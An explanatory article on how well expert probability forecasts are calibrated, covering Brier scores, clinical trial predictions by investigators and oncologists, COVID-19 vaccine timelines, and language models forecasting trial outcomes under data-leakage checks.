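# Expert probability estimates for untested medical and technological outcomes: their calibration and their dependence on how the question is put

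## What is a calibrated probability, and can an untested outcome have one?

Doctors, investors and governments often have to decide about a technique before it has any record of successes and failures, so they ask experts how likely it is to work. The procedure for turning a person's judgement into a number is called elicitation. Researchers have used it for new drugs, vaccines built by new methods, future AI systems and some much more unusual prospects.

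*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a survey that 334 US physicians answered in October 2025. The physicians had to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain looked intact down to the synapses. They then estimated the probability that enough of the information behind memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, "even in the distant future". The median estimate was 25.5%. The question specified neither a year nor a test that would settle it.

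A single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 25.5% was right or wrong. If a surgeon in 2200 revived such a patient with memories intact, the estimate would not have been a mistake, because the physician who gave it had allowed about one chance in four for that outcome. Nor would it have been a mistake if neuroscientists found the memories gone. The same is true of any probability other than 0% or 100%, so people who study forecasts look at many of them at once.

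### Scoring a batch of forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, about 30% of the things she puts at 30% happen, about 80% of the things she puts at 80% happen, and so on. To measure calibration, a researcher collects many forecasts whose outcomes are known, groups them by probability (60% to 69%, for example), and compares the average forecast in each group with the share that came true. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early research and reported that weather forecasters did quite well in these studies, while most other people did badly.

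Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) gives the example of someone who assigns every baseball team a 50% chance of winning its next game. This person will be well calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish likely winners from likely losers. They lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

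The Brier score takes in both qualities. For *n* forecasts with probabilities *p*, and outcomes *y* that equal 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is the average squared miss:

BS = ((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²) / n

A lower score is better, zero is perfect, and always forecasting 50% scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scores are twice what the modern formula gives.

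In an invented example, an expert gives each of ten new treatments a 60% chance of success in its first trial, and four succeed. The squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for each success and 0.6² = 0.36 for each failure, for an average of 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have reduced the average to 0.25, and saying 40% would have reduced it to 0.24.

That 40% forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten treatments but cannot tell the good ones from the bad, so the forecasts would not help a hospital that had to choose three of them. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score to measure calibration and discrimination separately, and Lichtenstein and colleagues set out his method. The score equals the unpredictability of the batch (here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination, which Murphy called resolution.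 The table adds two invented forecasters to the first three.

| Forecasts for the ten treatments | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 50% for all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% for five (three succeed), 20% for five (one succeeds) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 95% for the four that succeed, 85% for the six that fail | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

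The forecaster in the last row has the worst score in the table but ranks the treatments perfectly. Someone who knew that this forecaster's probabilities were inflated could subtract most of the inflation and get excellent advice. Correcting the scale can't improve the forecasts of someone who gives every treatment 40%, because those forecasts don't show which treatments are more likely to work.

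Ten outcomes are also very few. If all ten treatments had independent 60% chances of success, four or fewer would succeed about one time in six, by bad luck alone. With a hundred such treatments, the chance of forty or fewer successes would be below one in ten thousand.

### Base rates, optimism and overconfidence

The 40% forecaster had an unfair advantage in knowing the batch's success rate, which nobody knows beforehand. Brier saw the same problem with rain forecasts. It rained on three of his ten sample occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%. A forecaster without hindsight would have had to use climate records, and a 20% forecast from those records would have scored only slightly worse (0.22 against 0.21, in modern units).

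The figure from the records is a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the outcome occurred. The past cases counted as similar are the reference class. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) needed a base rate for whether a clinical trial recruits all the patients it plans to. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they took 8,093 registered trials as the reference class and found that 54.0% had done so.

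For an untested outcome, the first difficulty is choosing a reference class. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared the physicians' 25.5% estimate with success rates for accepted treatments of last resort. Of patients who receive cardiopulmonary resuscitation outside hospital, 22.0% survive to admission, and of those whose chests surgeons open in the emergency department, 7.8% leave hospital alive. They offered these rates as comparisons, and the procedures would make poor reference classes because both have worked many times. A sceptic could choose all attempts to revive a preserved person, for which the success rate so far is zero, while an enthusiast could choose medical feats once thought impossible that doctors now perform, which are all successes by definition. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, had the same problem with a far more ordinary quantity,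 the number of objects that would go into orbit in 2010, and asked what set of equivalent cases an expert could count.

Base rates also help to separate two kinds of error. Optimism means giving favourable outcomes higher probabilities than their frequency warrants, and pessimism is the reverse. The trial leaders whom Benjamin and colleagues questioned put their chance of full recruitment at 78.8% on average, and 42.7% of their trials got there. That is optimism. Overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, in whichever direction. Imagine a forecaster who says 95% about events that happen 75% of the time, and 5% about equally many events that happen 25% of the time. Her average forecast is exactly right, so she is neither an optimist nor a pessimist, but she is badly overconfident. The expert who said 60% for the ten treatments is the opposite case, because 60% is no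 more extreme than the correct 40%, and the whole error is optimism. (Usage varies. Lichtenstein and colleagues call anyone overconfident whose statements come true less often than stated, which runs the two errors together whenever all the statements are about good news.)

Experts who give a range instead of a probability can also be overconfident, by making the range too narrow. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times in ten, but according to Clemen and Lichtendahl, many assessors' 90% ranges contain it only 40% to 60% of the time.

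### One estimate, one outcome

These measures all require a set of forecasts. For the 25.5% estimate alone, the Brier score would be 0.065 if the information turns out to be lost and 0.555 if it turns out to have survived, but neither score measures calibration. On a single question, the best score always goes to the forecaster who gave the actual outcome the highest probability, so someone who only answers 0% or 100% has a decent chance of coming first.

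Having 334 physicians answer does not help either, because they all answered the same question. That question has one outcome, so the event will have happened for either all of their estimates or none of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about a milder version of this problem, in which experimenters ask many people only a handful of questions and a few deceptive items make everyone look miscalibrated.

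They also gave a numerical example. If a judge gives a statement a 70% probability and it turns out to be false, that doesn't invalidate the estimate. But if a judge gives 10,000 independent statements a 70% probability and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge. Calibration is a property of a person or procedure over a set of questions. So the probability of an untested outcome can come from a calibrated source, but it has no calibration of its own.

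In practice, an estimate can be compared only with outcomes, not with a true probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues, following the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, hold that a probability is a degree of belief and that there is no correct value in the world to check it against. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), who work on forecasts by language models, do refer to true probabilities in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, but add that nobody ever observes them.

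### Doubt about a fact and variation between patients

A 25% chance that a new treatment will help a patient can mean either that the treatment works and will help about one patient in four, or that it will help nearly everyone if the idea behind it is right, but the idea is probably wrong. After one clear success, a doctor with the first belief would still give the next patient about a 25% chance, while a doctor with the second would raise the estimate to nearly 100%.

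Psychologists call doubt about a fact epistemic uncertainty and chance variation aleatory uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen point out in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (2011) that the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound involved both. Whether bin Laden was living there was a question of fact, which Barack Obama described as "a 55/45 situation". Whether the mission would go to plan depended partly on chance, since the same raid run several times would succeed on some nights and fail on others. More intelligence could have reduced the doubt about bin Laden's presence but could not have removed the role of chance in the mission.

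The physicians' 25.5% is almost entirely of the first kind, since an intact-looking brain either still holds the information or doesn't. The resuscitation figure is nearly all of the second kind. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues concede this difference when they compare the two. A hospital that attempts to resuscitate a thousand patients, at a 22% success rate, can expect roughly 220 to reach admission. An organisation that preserves a thousand brains under the ideal conditions of the survey question should expect either nearly a thousand successes or almost none.

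This also undermines calibration as a test, even when there is a batch of forecasts to check. If the ten treatments all depend on one unproven mechanism, an expert may have excellent reasons for giving each a 60% chance of working. But they will succeed or fail together, so the observed frequency will be close to 0% or 100%, and the expert can see in advance that she will look miscalibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives the general result for events that the forecaster has no reason to treat differently from one another. If she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, she can always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she can expect it only if she regards the events as independent. Forecasts about untested techniques usually come without feedback, and the techniques often share their riskiest assumption.

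People also seem to use the probability scale differently for the two kinds of doubt. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. Some read only that Chicago would play Detroit on March 21st, and on average gave Chicago a 72% chance of winning. Others read that the teams would meet on three dates, including March 21st, and gave Chicago 63% for that same game. Across all three match-ups, answers were closer to 50% when fans were reminded that the game was one of several. An untested outcome nearly always looks like a one-off, so experts may be giving more extreme probabilities than they would if they could picture it as one of a series.

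### Three indirect checks

While the outcome is unknown, evidence about an estimate has to come from other sources. The three main sources each rest on an assumption that they can't test.

The first is the record of the same people, or of people like them, on similar questions that have since resolved. Using it relies on the strong assumption that the old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that nothing about the new one suggests the experts would do better or worse on it. A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them domain experts and the rest superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their estimates of catastrophic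 risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters may still be better judges of the distant future, but they didn't agree about it, so their record gives little help in choosing between the long-range estimates.

The second check is logical consistency, which can be checked without knowing any outcomes. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives further examples. Two wordings of one question should get the same answer, and a forecast of how many people will have climbed Everest can't be lower for a later year than for an earlier one. A physician who gave 25% to the survival of the information and 30% to a revival with memories intact would be wrong whatever is discovered later, because such a revival requires the information to survive.

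Such tests are easy to pass, though. Someone who says 90% for an event and 10% against it is consistent even if the 90% is absurd. The tests are therefore evidence of accuracy only if people who contradict themselves less also know more. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found some support for this among AI forecasters, on questions that resolved within months. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks, though other checks predicted little. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not improve its accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model simply reconcile a set of conflicting forecasts, every contradiction disappeared but the Brier score got about 4% worse. A model that they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast improved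 both consistency and the Brier score, which suggests that the gain comes from going back to the evidence rather than from making the numbers agree.

The third check uses seed questions, which are questions from the expert's own field whose answers the questioner knows or soon will. Many experts do poorly on them. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that in 33 applications of one standard method, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In a study of space debris that Clemen and Lichtendahl reanalysed, one expert gave 90% ranges for 26 quantities, and 18 of the true values fell outside them, when two or three would be expected.

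Seed questions are useful only if skill on them carries over to the question of interest. That is plausible when the questions are similar, as when an engineer estimates last year's debris and then next year's. Physicians could answer seed questions about survival after cardiac arrest, where they have patients and records to learn from, but none of them has seen an attempt to revive a preserved patient succeed or fail.

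## How well do medical experts predict clinical trials?

Clinical trials let researchers score many medical forecasts. Organizers usually register a trial in advance, stating its primary outcome (the result that will decide whether it succeeded), how many patients they plan to recruit and when they expect to finish. Before anyone knows the answers, experts can estimate the probability that the trial will succeed, reach its recruitment target and finish on time. The answers often arrive within a few years.

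Between 2013 and 2017, Benjamin and colleagues contacted the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, the people who knew those trials best, and 740 replied. Each gave separate probabilities that the trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, recruit all its planned participants, and close on time. (A result is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect.) By June 2019, the researchers knew the primary outcome of 104 trials, the final recruitment of 281, and whether 536 had closed on time.

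The investigators were too optimistic about all three outcomes. On average, they gave their trials a 59.6% chance of a positive result, but 43.3% had one. The gap was wider for full recruitment and widest for closing on time. They gave closing on time an average chance of 72.2%, but only 13.4% of the trials did. In a reference class of 7,327 trials, 27.3% closed on time, and a forecaster who gave that figure for each of the investigators' trials would have had a Brier score of 0.14. The investigators scored 0.52, about twice as bad as saying 50% every time.

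The experts' forecasts of the primary outcome ranked the trials fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, but their Brier score was 0.25, the same as they would have got by always saying 50%.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows how both can be true. With 43.3% of trials positive, the unpredictability of the outcomes contributed about 0.25 to the score. Poor calibration added a penalty of 0.064, so the credit for discrimination that cancelled it out must have been about 0.06. A funder with many of these forecasts could therefore have forecast better than the investigators by keeping their ranking of the trials and correcting the probabilities. The forecasts of closing dates had almost no useful ranking to keep, since their AUC was 0.55 and their credit for discrimination works out at roughly zero. Their calibration penalty was 0.406.

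Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, nobody paid them for accuracy, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five, so some may not have thought very hard. Some may also have expressed more confidence in their own trial than they felt. Benjamin and colleagues also suspect that trials with positive results are reported sooner. If so, positive results were overrepresented among the 104 scored trials, and the investigators were even more overoptimistic about results than the measured gap suggests.

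### Experts with no stake in the trial

Jonathan Kimmelman, a research ethicist at McGill University, worked on both the investigator survey and a study of oncologists outside the trials. In that study, 137 specialists in lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer estimated the probability that ongoing randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, would have positive primary outcomes. Each oncologist saw five trials from their own specialty.

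The experts gave the trials an average 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% were positive, so if anything the experts were slightly pessimistic. Their average forecast was also close to a plausible base rate. *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials* (2022) reports that 62 of 186 mid-stage cancer trials, or 33%, met their primary endpoint.

The oncologists' mean Brier score was 0.29, which is better than the 0.33 expected from picking numbers at random between 0 and 100 but worse than always saying 50%. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post, in *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, that they would have done better to abstain. Their AUC was 0.52, so they could barely tell the positive trials from the others.

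A constant forecast of 40% would have scored 0.24, which is 0.05 better than the experts did. Nearly all of that difference arose because the experts varied their forecasts from trial to trial without knowing which trials were more likely to succeed. Their average forecast was about right, so they were overconfident but not too optimistic overall.

A very similar study, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), had different results. It collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 ongoing trials from 148 experts in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. These experts scored better than a forecaster who always says 50%, had a calibration penalty of only 0.01, and discriminated about as well as the investigators had.

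| Forecasters and event | Trials scored | Mean forecast | Events that happened | Brier score | Calibration penalty | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.76 |
| Investigators, full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.150 | 0.64 |
| Investigators, closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.406 | 0.55 |
| Lung, colorectal and genitourinary oncologists, positive result | 15 | 34% | 40% | 0.29 | – | 0.52 |
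| Breast and blood cancer experts, positive result (without / with training) | 25 | – | – | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.70 / 0.73 |

Kimmelman, who worked on both studies, called cancer specialists' skill at predicting trial outcomes "surprisingly high" in the breast and blood cancer results, which were still unpublished at the time.

Chance could account for a lot of the difference. The three specialties had five trials each, and six of the 15 trials were positive. That gives only 54 pairs of a trial that was positive and one that wasn't, and someone who ranked 15 such trials at random would get an AUC between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of attempts. Having 137 people rank the trials doesn't add outcomes. When the oncologists' forecasts were averaged into one per trial, the 95% interval for the Brier score ran from 0.16 to 0.36, which includes both good and very poor forecasting. Having 25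 trials instead of 15 reduces the uncertainty only a little.

The two batches may also have differed in difficulty. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post that companies launch large final-stage cancer trials surprisingly often without any supporting mid-stage trial. A specialist should find it fairly easy to rank a drug with no mid-stage trial below one with a strong mid-stage result, and much harder to rank drugs that all have similar, middling evidence. The published scores don't show that the oncologists had the harder batch, but the investigators' results fit this explanation. Their 104 trials included drugs, supplements, devices and behavioural treatments, some without randomisation, and such a mixture is probably easier to rank than a handful of lung cancer trials.

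The diseases differed as well, and so did the experts. Kimmelman also thought that better incentives might have changed the oncologists' answers.

Judging by the numbers alone, experts probably have a modest ability to rank trials, though it doesn't show up in every batch. The two larger sets both point towards this, and the 15-trial result is too imprecise to rule it out. The headline of "worse than 50%" makes the evidence that experts are useless look much stronger than it is, because that headline mostly reflects overconfidence.

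### Training and averaging

Doussau and colleagues designed their study to test whether training improves forecasts. Half of the experts first forecast five recently completed trials and saw how accurate they had been. They did no better on the ongoing trials than the experts without this training (p = 0.51).

These experts were already close to calibrated, so there was little for the training to correct. Feedback of this kind can teach people that their probabilities are too high or too extreme, but five outcomes teach very little. If a perfectly calibrated expert gave each of five trials a 40% chance of success, there would be about a one in six chance that either none or at least four would succeed, and the expert might then change their approach unnecessarily. Longer training might still help people whose calibration is bad, such as the investigators who predicted closing dates.

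Averaging the oncologists' forecasts, a simpler remedy, improved their Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, but the AUC of the averaged forecasts was only 0.43. Both results make sense if the oncologists' disagreements were mostly noise. Averaging a forecast of 70% with one of 10% gives 40%, which reduces the penalty for extreme answers. But averaging can't identify which trials are more likely to succeed if the individual forecasts contain no information about that.

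Averaging forecasts also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, recruited 71 neurology experts to forecast three large trials that were about to close, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and the motor neurone disease ALS. The experts predicted the results in both the placebo and treatment groups. The researchers scored the averaged forecasts with a version of the Brier score for ordered categories, which penalizes near misses less than large ones, and compared them with a deliberately noncommittal forecast.

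| Trial | Averaged experts | Noncommittal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| ALS | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The experts' average was far worse than the noncommittal forecast for stroke and about equal to it for the other two diseases. Only 18% of the experts beat the noncommittal forecast, and only 44% gave a 95% confidence range that contained the actual result. Three trials are too few to establish how well neurologists predict in general, but the experts' ranges were clearly too narrow for these three.

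Some of the neurologists were co-investigators on the trials. They were about as accurate as the independent experts and, according to Benjamin and colleagues, no more optimistic about the treatments. This is weak evidence that involvement in a trial isn't enough to explain the optimism of principal investigators.

Betting markets are another way to pool forecasts. Allyn (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*, reports that two prediction-market companies now let people bet on trial results and US drug approvals. The companies say the prices give patients valuable information, while researchers warn of insider trading and interference with trials. Insider trading would also make the markets hard to use as evidence about forecasting, because a large bet by someone who has seen the data would make the price more accurate without anyone having predicted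 the result.

### Could the expert be right and the trial wrong?

An expert who correctly believed that a treatment works can still get a bad score for predicting a positive result, because an effective treatment can miss statistical significance in a trial. This weakness affects all the scores for positive results.

Trials of effective treatments routinely fail to produce a statistically significant result. Researchers choose the size of a trial to give it a certain power, meaning the probability of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they assume. Power of 80% is common, so even when the assumption is correct, one in five such trials fails to reach significance. Many more fail if the true effect is smaller than assumed.

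*Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* (Ridgeon, Bellomo and colleagues, 2017) includes an intensive care trial that planned to give 568 patients with severe pneumonia either ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, or a placebo. Its designers assumed that the drug would reduce deaths by 11 percentage points, from 33% to 22%. Clinicians typically thought that 3 points was the most it could plausibly achieve, and detecting a reduction of that size would take 7,522 patients. If the drug did reduce deaths by 3 points, a trial of 568 patients would have only about a 12% chance of reaching statistical significance.

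Stewart and Kurzrock (2013), in *Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial*, describe a related problem in cancer trials. Several mutations can cause the same type of tumour, so a drug may work well against one mutation and still show no significant benefit across all the patients in a trial. Doctors may then discard a drug that would have helped some patients.

Benjamin and colleagues asked investigators how likely their trial was to reach statistical significance, not whether the treatment worked, so the investigators should have allowed for the risk that an effective treatment would miss significance. The researchers point out that an investigator whose trial has 80% power should rarely give a probability above 80%, but 22% of the investigators said 90% or more.

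But perhaps many investigators read the question as "does my treatment work?" If 59.6% of the treatments did work, as they predicted, then with 80% power and a 2.5% chance that a useless treatment shows a significant benefit by luck, about 49% of the trials would be positive. The actual figure was 43.3%. So this misreading could account for around two thirds of the gap, and for all of it if the real power was nearer 70%. The evidence that investigators are too optimistic about their treatments is therefore fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that they are too optimistic about recruitment and deadlines, because those outcomes don't depend on a significance test.

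But the fact that effective treatments sometimes miss significance in their trials can't explain why the oncologists couldn't tell positive trials from negative ones. If half the treatments worked, a forecaster who knew for certain which ones did would have an AUC of about 0.9 if the trials had 80% power, and about 0.8 if they had 50% power. The oncologists' AUC of 0.52 is far below both.

Trials also produce false positives. Ridgeon and colleagues consider 100 trials in which only ten of the treatments have the assumed effect. At 90% power, an average of nine of the ten produce significant results, but so do an average of 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so a significant result is correct only 67% of the time. Whether this matters in practice depends on how plausible the treatments were at the start, and experts disagree widely about that. Ridgeon and colleagues asked 166 clinicians how likely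 the treatments in ten ongoing intensive-care trials were to reduce deaths by at least as much as the trials' designers had assumed. The median answer was 15%, but for most of the trials, answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that investigators who know they can't recruit thousands of patients may assume a large effect because it justifies a small trial. The large assumed effects therefore may not be more evidence of optimism among trial designers.

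### Picking a treatment for COVID-19

In May 2020, Cabral, Braga and Mota (2021), in *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, surveyed 1,008 researchers who had recently published on viruses. Respondents chose among 36 treatments by first picking the group of treatments most likely to succeed within six months, and then the most promising treatment in that group.

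Remdesivir, an antiviral drug, came first with 22.4%. Antibodies from recovered patients got 6.3% and their blood plasma 3.8%. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, got 0.7%, or about seven people.

Dexamethasone was probably the most effective of these drugs. A large British trial reported a benefit soon afterwards, and a separate meta-analysis of several trials of dexamethasone and similar steroids found fewer deaths within 28 days. By early 2021 there was moderately good evidence that remdesivir shortened symptoms and time on a ventilator, but its effect on deaths was still uncertain.

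Respondents who claimed good knowledge of the field were almost twice as likely to choose remdesivir as those who claimed only some. Virus specialists may have favored drugs that attack the virus over dexamethasone, which calms the patient's immune response. But only 2.6% of respondents chose hydroxychloroquine, even though it was in more trials than any other drug at the time, and later studies found no significant reduction in deaths.

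Cabral and colleagues conclude that the expectations were broadly in line with later results. That is fair for the vaccines, since the respondents' two favourites both won approval, but generous for the drugs, since hardly any of about a thousand specialists ranked the best one, dexamethasone, first. This doesn't show that the experts thought dexamethasone would fail. Someone who gave remdesivir a 30% chance and dexamethasone 25% would have chosen remdesivir, and so would someone who gave dexamethasone no chance at all. Respondents who preferred antivirals as a group also never got the option of naming a steroid. Without probabilities, the experts' calibration can't be measured.

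### Forecasts by AI systems

Several research groups have given the same task to AI language models. The main difficulty is that a model's training data may include the results of past trials. According to *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, three commercial models classified the results of cancer trials with 63% to 67% accuracy when given only a DOI, the code that identifies a published article.

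In October 2026, Fezzi (2026, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*) asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion instead of stopping early. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an AUC of 0.923, far higher than any in the human studies. However, predicting whether a trial finished is different from predicting whether the drug worked. Lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 15.7% of the stopped trials in her full dataset.

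Some of that came from a flaw in the data. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, so a low number can be a sign that the trial stopped early. Removing this number worsened Claude's score by only 0.024, but the models also recognised many of the trials. Given descriptions without titles or registration numbers, they supplied the exact registration number for 43% to 69% of the trials.

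Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials whose status became final only after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. The AUCs dropped to between 0.57 and 0.72, and Claude's was still the highest. Claude's training data ran six months longer than GPT-5.5's, so it could have included some of these outcomes. But Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was 0.01 on trials that only Claude's data could have covered and 0.24 on trials that finished too late for either model's. Memory would have produced the opposite pattern. The size of the 0.24 lead is very uncertain, because it comes from just 43 trials, nine of which had stopped.

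An AUC of 0.72 is higher than the investigators' 0.64 for recruitment and 0.55 for closing on time. The comparison is only rough, because the events are different and nobody asked human experts about Fezzi's trials.

The models underestimated how often trials would be completed, whereas the human investigators had been optimistic. Of the original 675 trials, 75.4% were completed, but the models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered either 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have scored by forecasting 75.4% for every trial. Rescaling its answers improved the score to 0.148 and made its ranking of the trials only slightly worse.

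*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of whether treatments work, using trials with no public results before a set date. It excludes any trial whose results turned up early in a search of journals, news stories, company reports and blogs. On 240 trials with results after August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about 74% accurate at predicting whether the treated group would do significantly better than the comparison group, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. On the less common questions about whether a trial would meet a stated endpoint, both scored only 58%. A small neural network trained on older trials scored about 68% on both kinds of question. Both language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

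Wang and colleagues also ran the models on an earlier batch, with results from February 2025 onwards. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on that batch's endpoint questions, and they suggest that it remembered some of the answers, because its training data extended past that date. That may partly explain its higher score. But GPT-5, which they don't list as contaminated, fell almost as far between the two batches, from 78% to 58%, so the later questions were probably harder. Differences in difficulty also make the two studies of cancer experts hard to compare.

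Commercial forecasters have a shorter record. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reports that in July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and predicted no significant benefit. Novartis's chief executive had expected sales of up to $5 billion a year, but the drug failed its trial in September. BioinvestGPT had given Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out, and five out of six were correct. Guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of six right about one time in nine.

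## Do experts expect too much or too little of new technologies?

Researchers have compared experts' forecasts about new technologies with what happened, and the errors go in both directions. Experts expected COVID-19 vaccines too late, and they have usually expected too little of AI. Over the same years, they expected far too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Someone forecasting a clinical trial can look up how thousands of earlier trials ended, but experts had no such record in 2020 for a vaccine against a new virus, or in 2022 for an AI system entering the International Mathematical Olympiad.

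### COVID-19 vaccines

At the end of June 2020, three COVID-19 vaccines were in final-stage trials and nobody knew whether any of them worked. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts that 28 vaccine experts made at that time. Their median estimate was that the general public in the United States or Canada would be able to get a vaccine in September or October 2021, about 15 months later. Every US state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021, after less than ten months.

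The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would show no benefit. That trial, of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, found an efficacy of 95%, meaning 95% fewer cases in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. The experts had correctly rated success as more likely than failure, and one trial can't show whether the right figure was their 60% or, say, 90%.

Kane and colleagues put the same questions to about 2,000 members of the public, whose median dates, August 2021 in the US and September 2021 in Canada, were slightly better than the experts'. The experts did better on the trial, which the typical member of the public gave a 55% chance of failing. Members of the public also disagreed with each other far more than the experts did, so getting a good median from them depended on asking many people.

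In *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu collected monthly forecasts from a smaller group from June to September 2020. The group included 10 experts in vaccines and infectious disease and 11 trained forecasters from the top 1% of users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Each participant gave a probability distribution over the possible dates or values, and the researchers averaged these distributions with equal weights.

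| Month of forecast | Event | Median forecast | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | A treatment improves survival in a large trial | March 2021 | July 2020 | 8 months late |
| June 2020 | A vaccine shows at least 70% efficacy | August 2021 | December 2020 | 8 months late |
| June 2020 | US or EU regulators approve a vaccine | May 2021 | December 2020 | 5 months late |
| July 2020 | US or EU regulators approve a vaccine | April 2021 | December 2020 | 4 months late |
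| August 2020 | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 | December 2020 | 2 months late |
| September 2020 | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | December 2020 | 1 month late |

The median forecast date was later than the actual approval date every time. The errors shrank, but much of that improvement came from the shorter time left to forecast rather than from learning. The approval took about half as long as the median forecast in June, and still only about two thirds as long as the one in September.

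For the approval dates, the group's ranges were much better than its medians. All four of its 80% ranges contained the true date, but they were wide, with the June range running from November 2020 to August 2022. To be ready in time, someone planning a vaccination campaign would have had to use the whole range rather than the median. The forecast for a treatment was worse, because the group gave only about a 6% chance that one would be proven to improve survival as early as July 2020, when the dexamethasone trial reported that benefit.

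The group also expected too little of the vaccines themselves. In August it gave a 51% chance that a vaccine with emergency authorisation would have an efficacy of 50% or less. The first three authorised vaccines had efficacies of 95%, 94% and 66%. The forecast looks strange even without these results, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set 50% as its minimum. Some of the group may have expected the FDA to lower its standards, as one participant had written in June that pressure on it to approve something would be "enormous". The group's median forecast for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine was 55%, and the reported efficacy was 61%.

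Trained forecasters scored slightly better than the experts on average, but the experts' pooled forecast was more accurate on both of the approval dates that McAndrew and colleagues scored. Neither result means much, because only six of the 26 questions had answers at the time. Several of the others were still open because they were about vaccines with an ordinary licence, and regulators had so far authorised vaccines only for emergency use.

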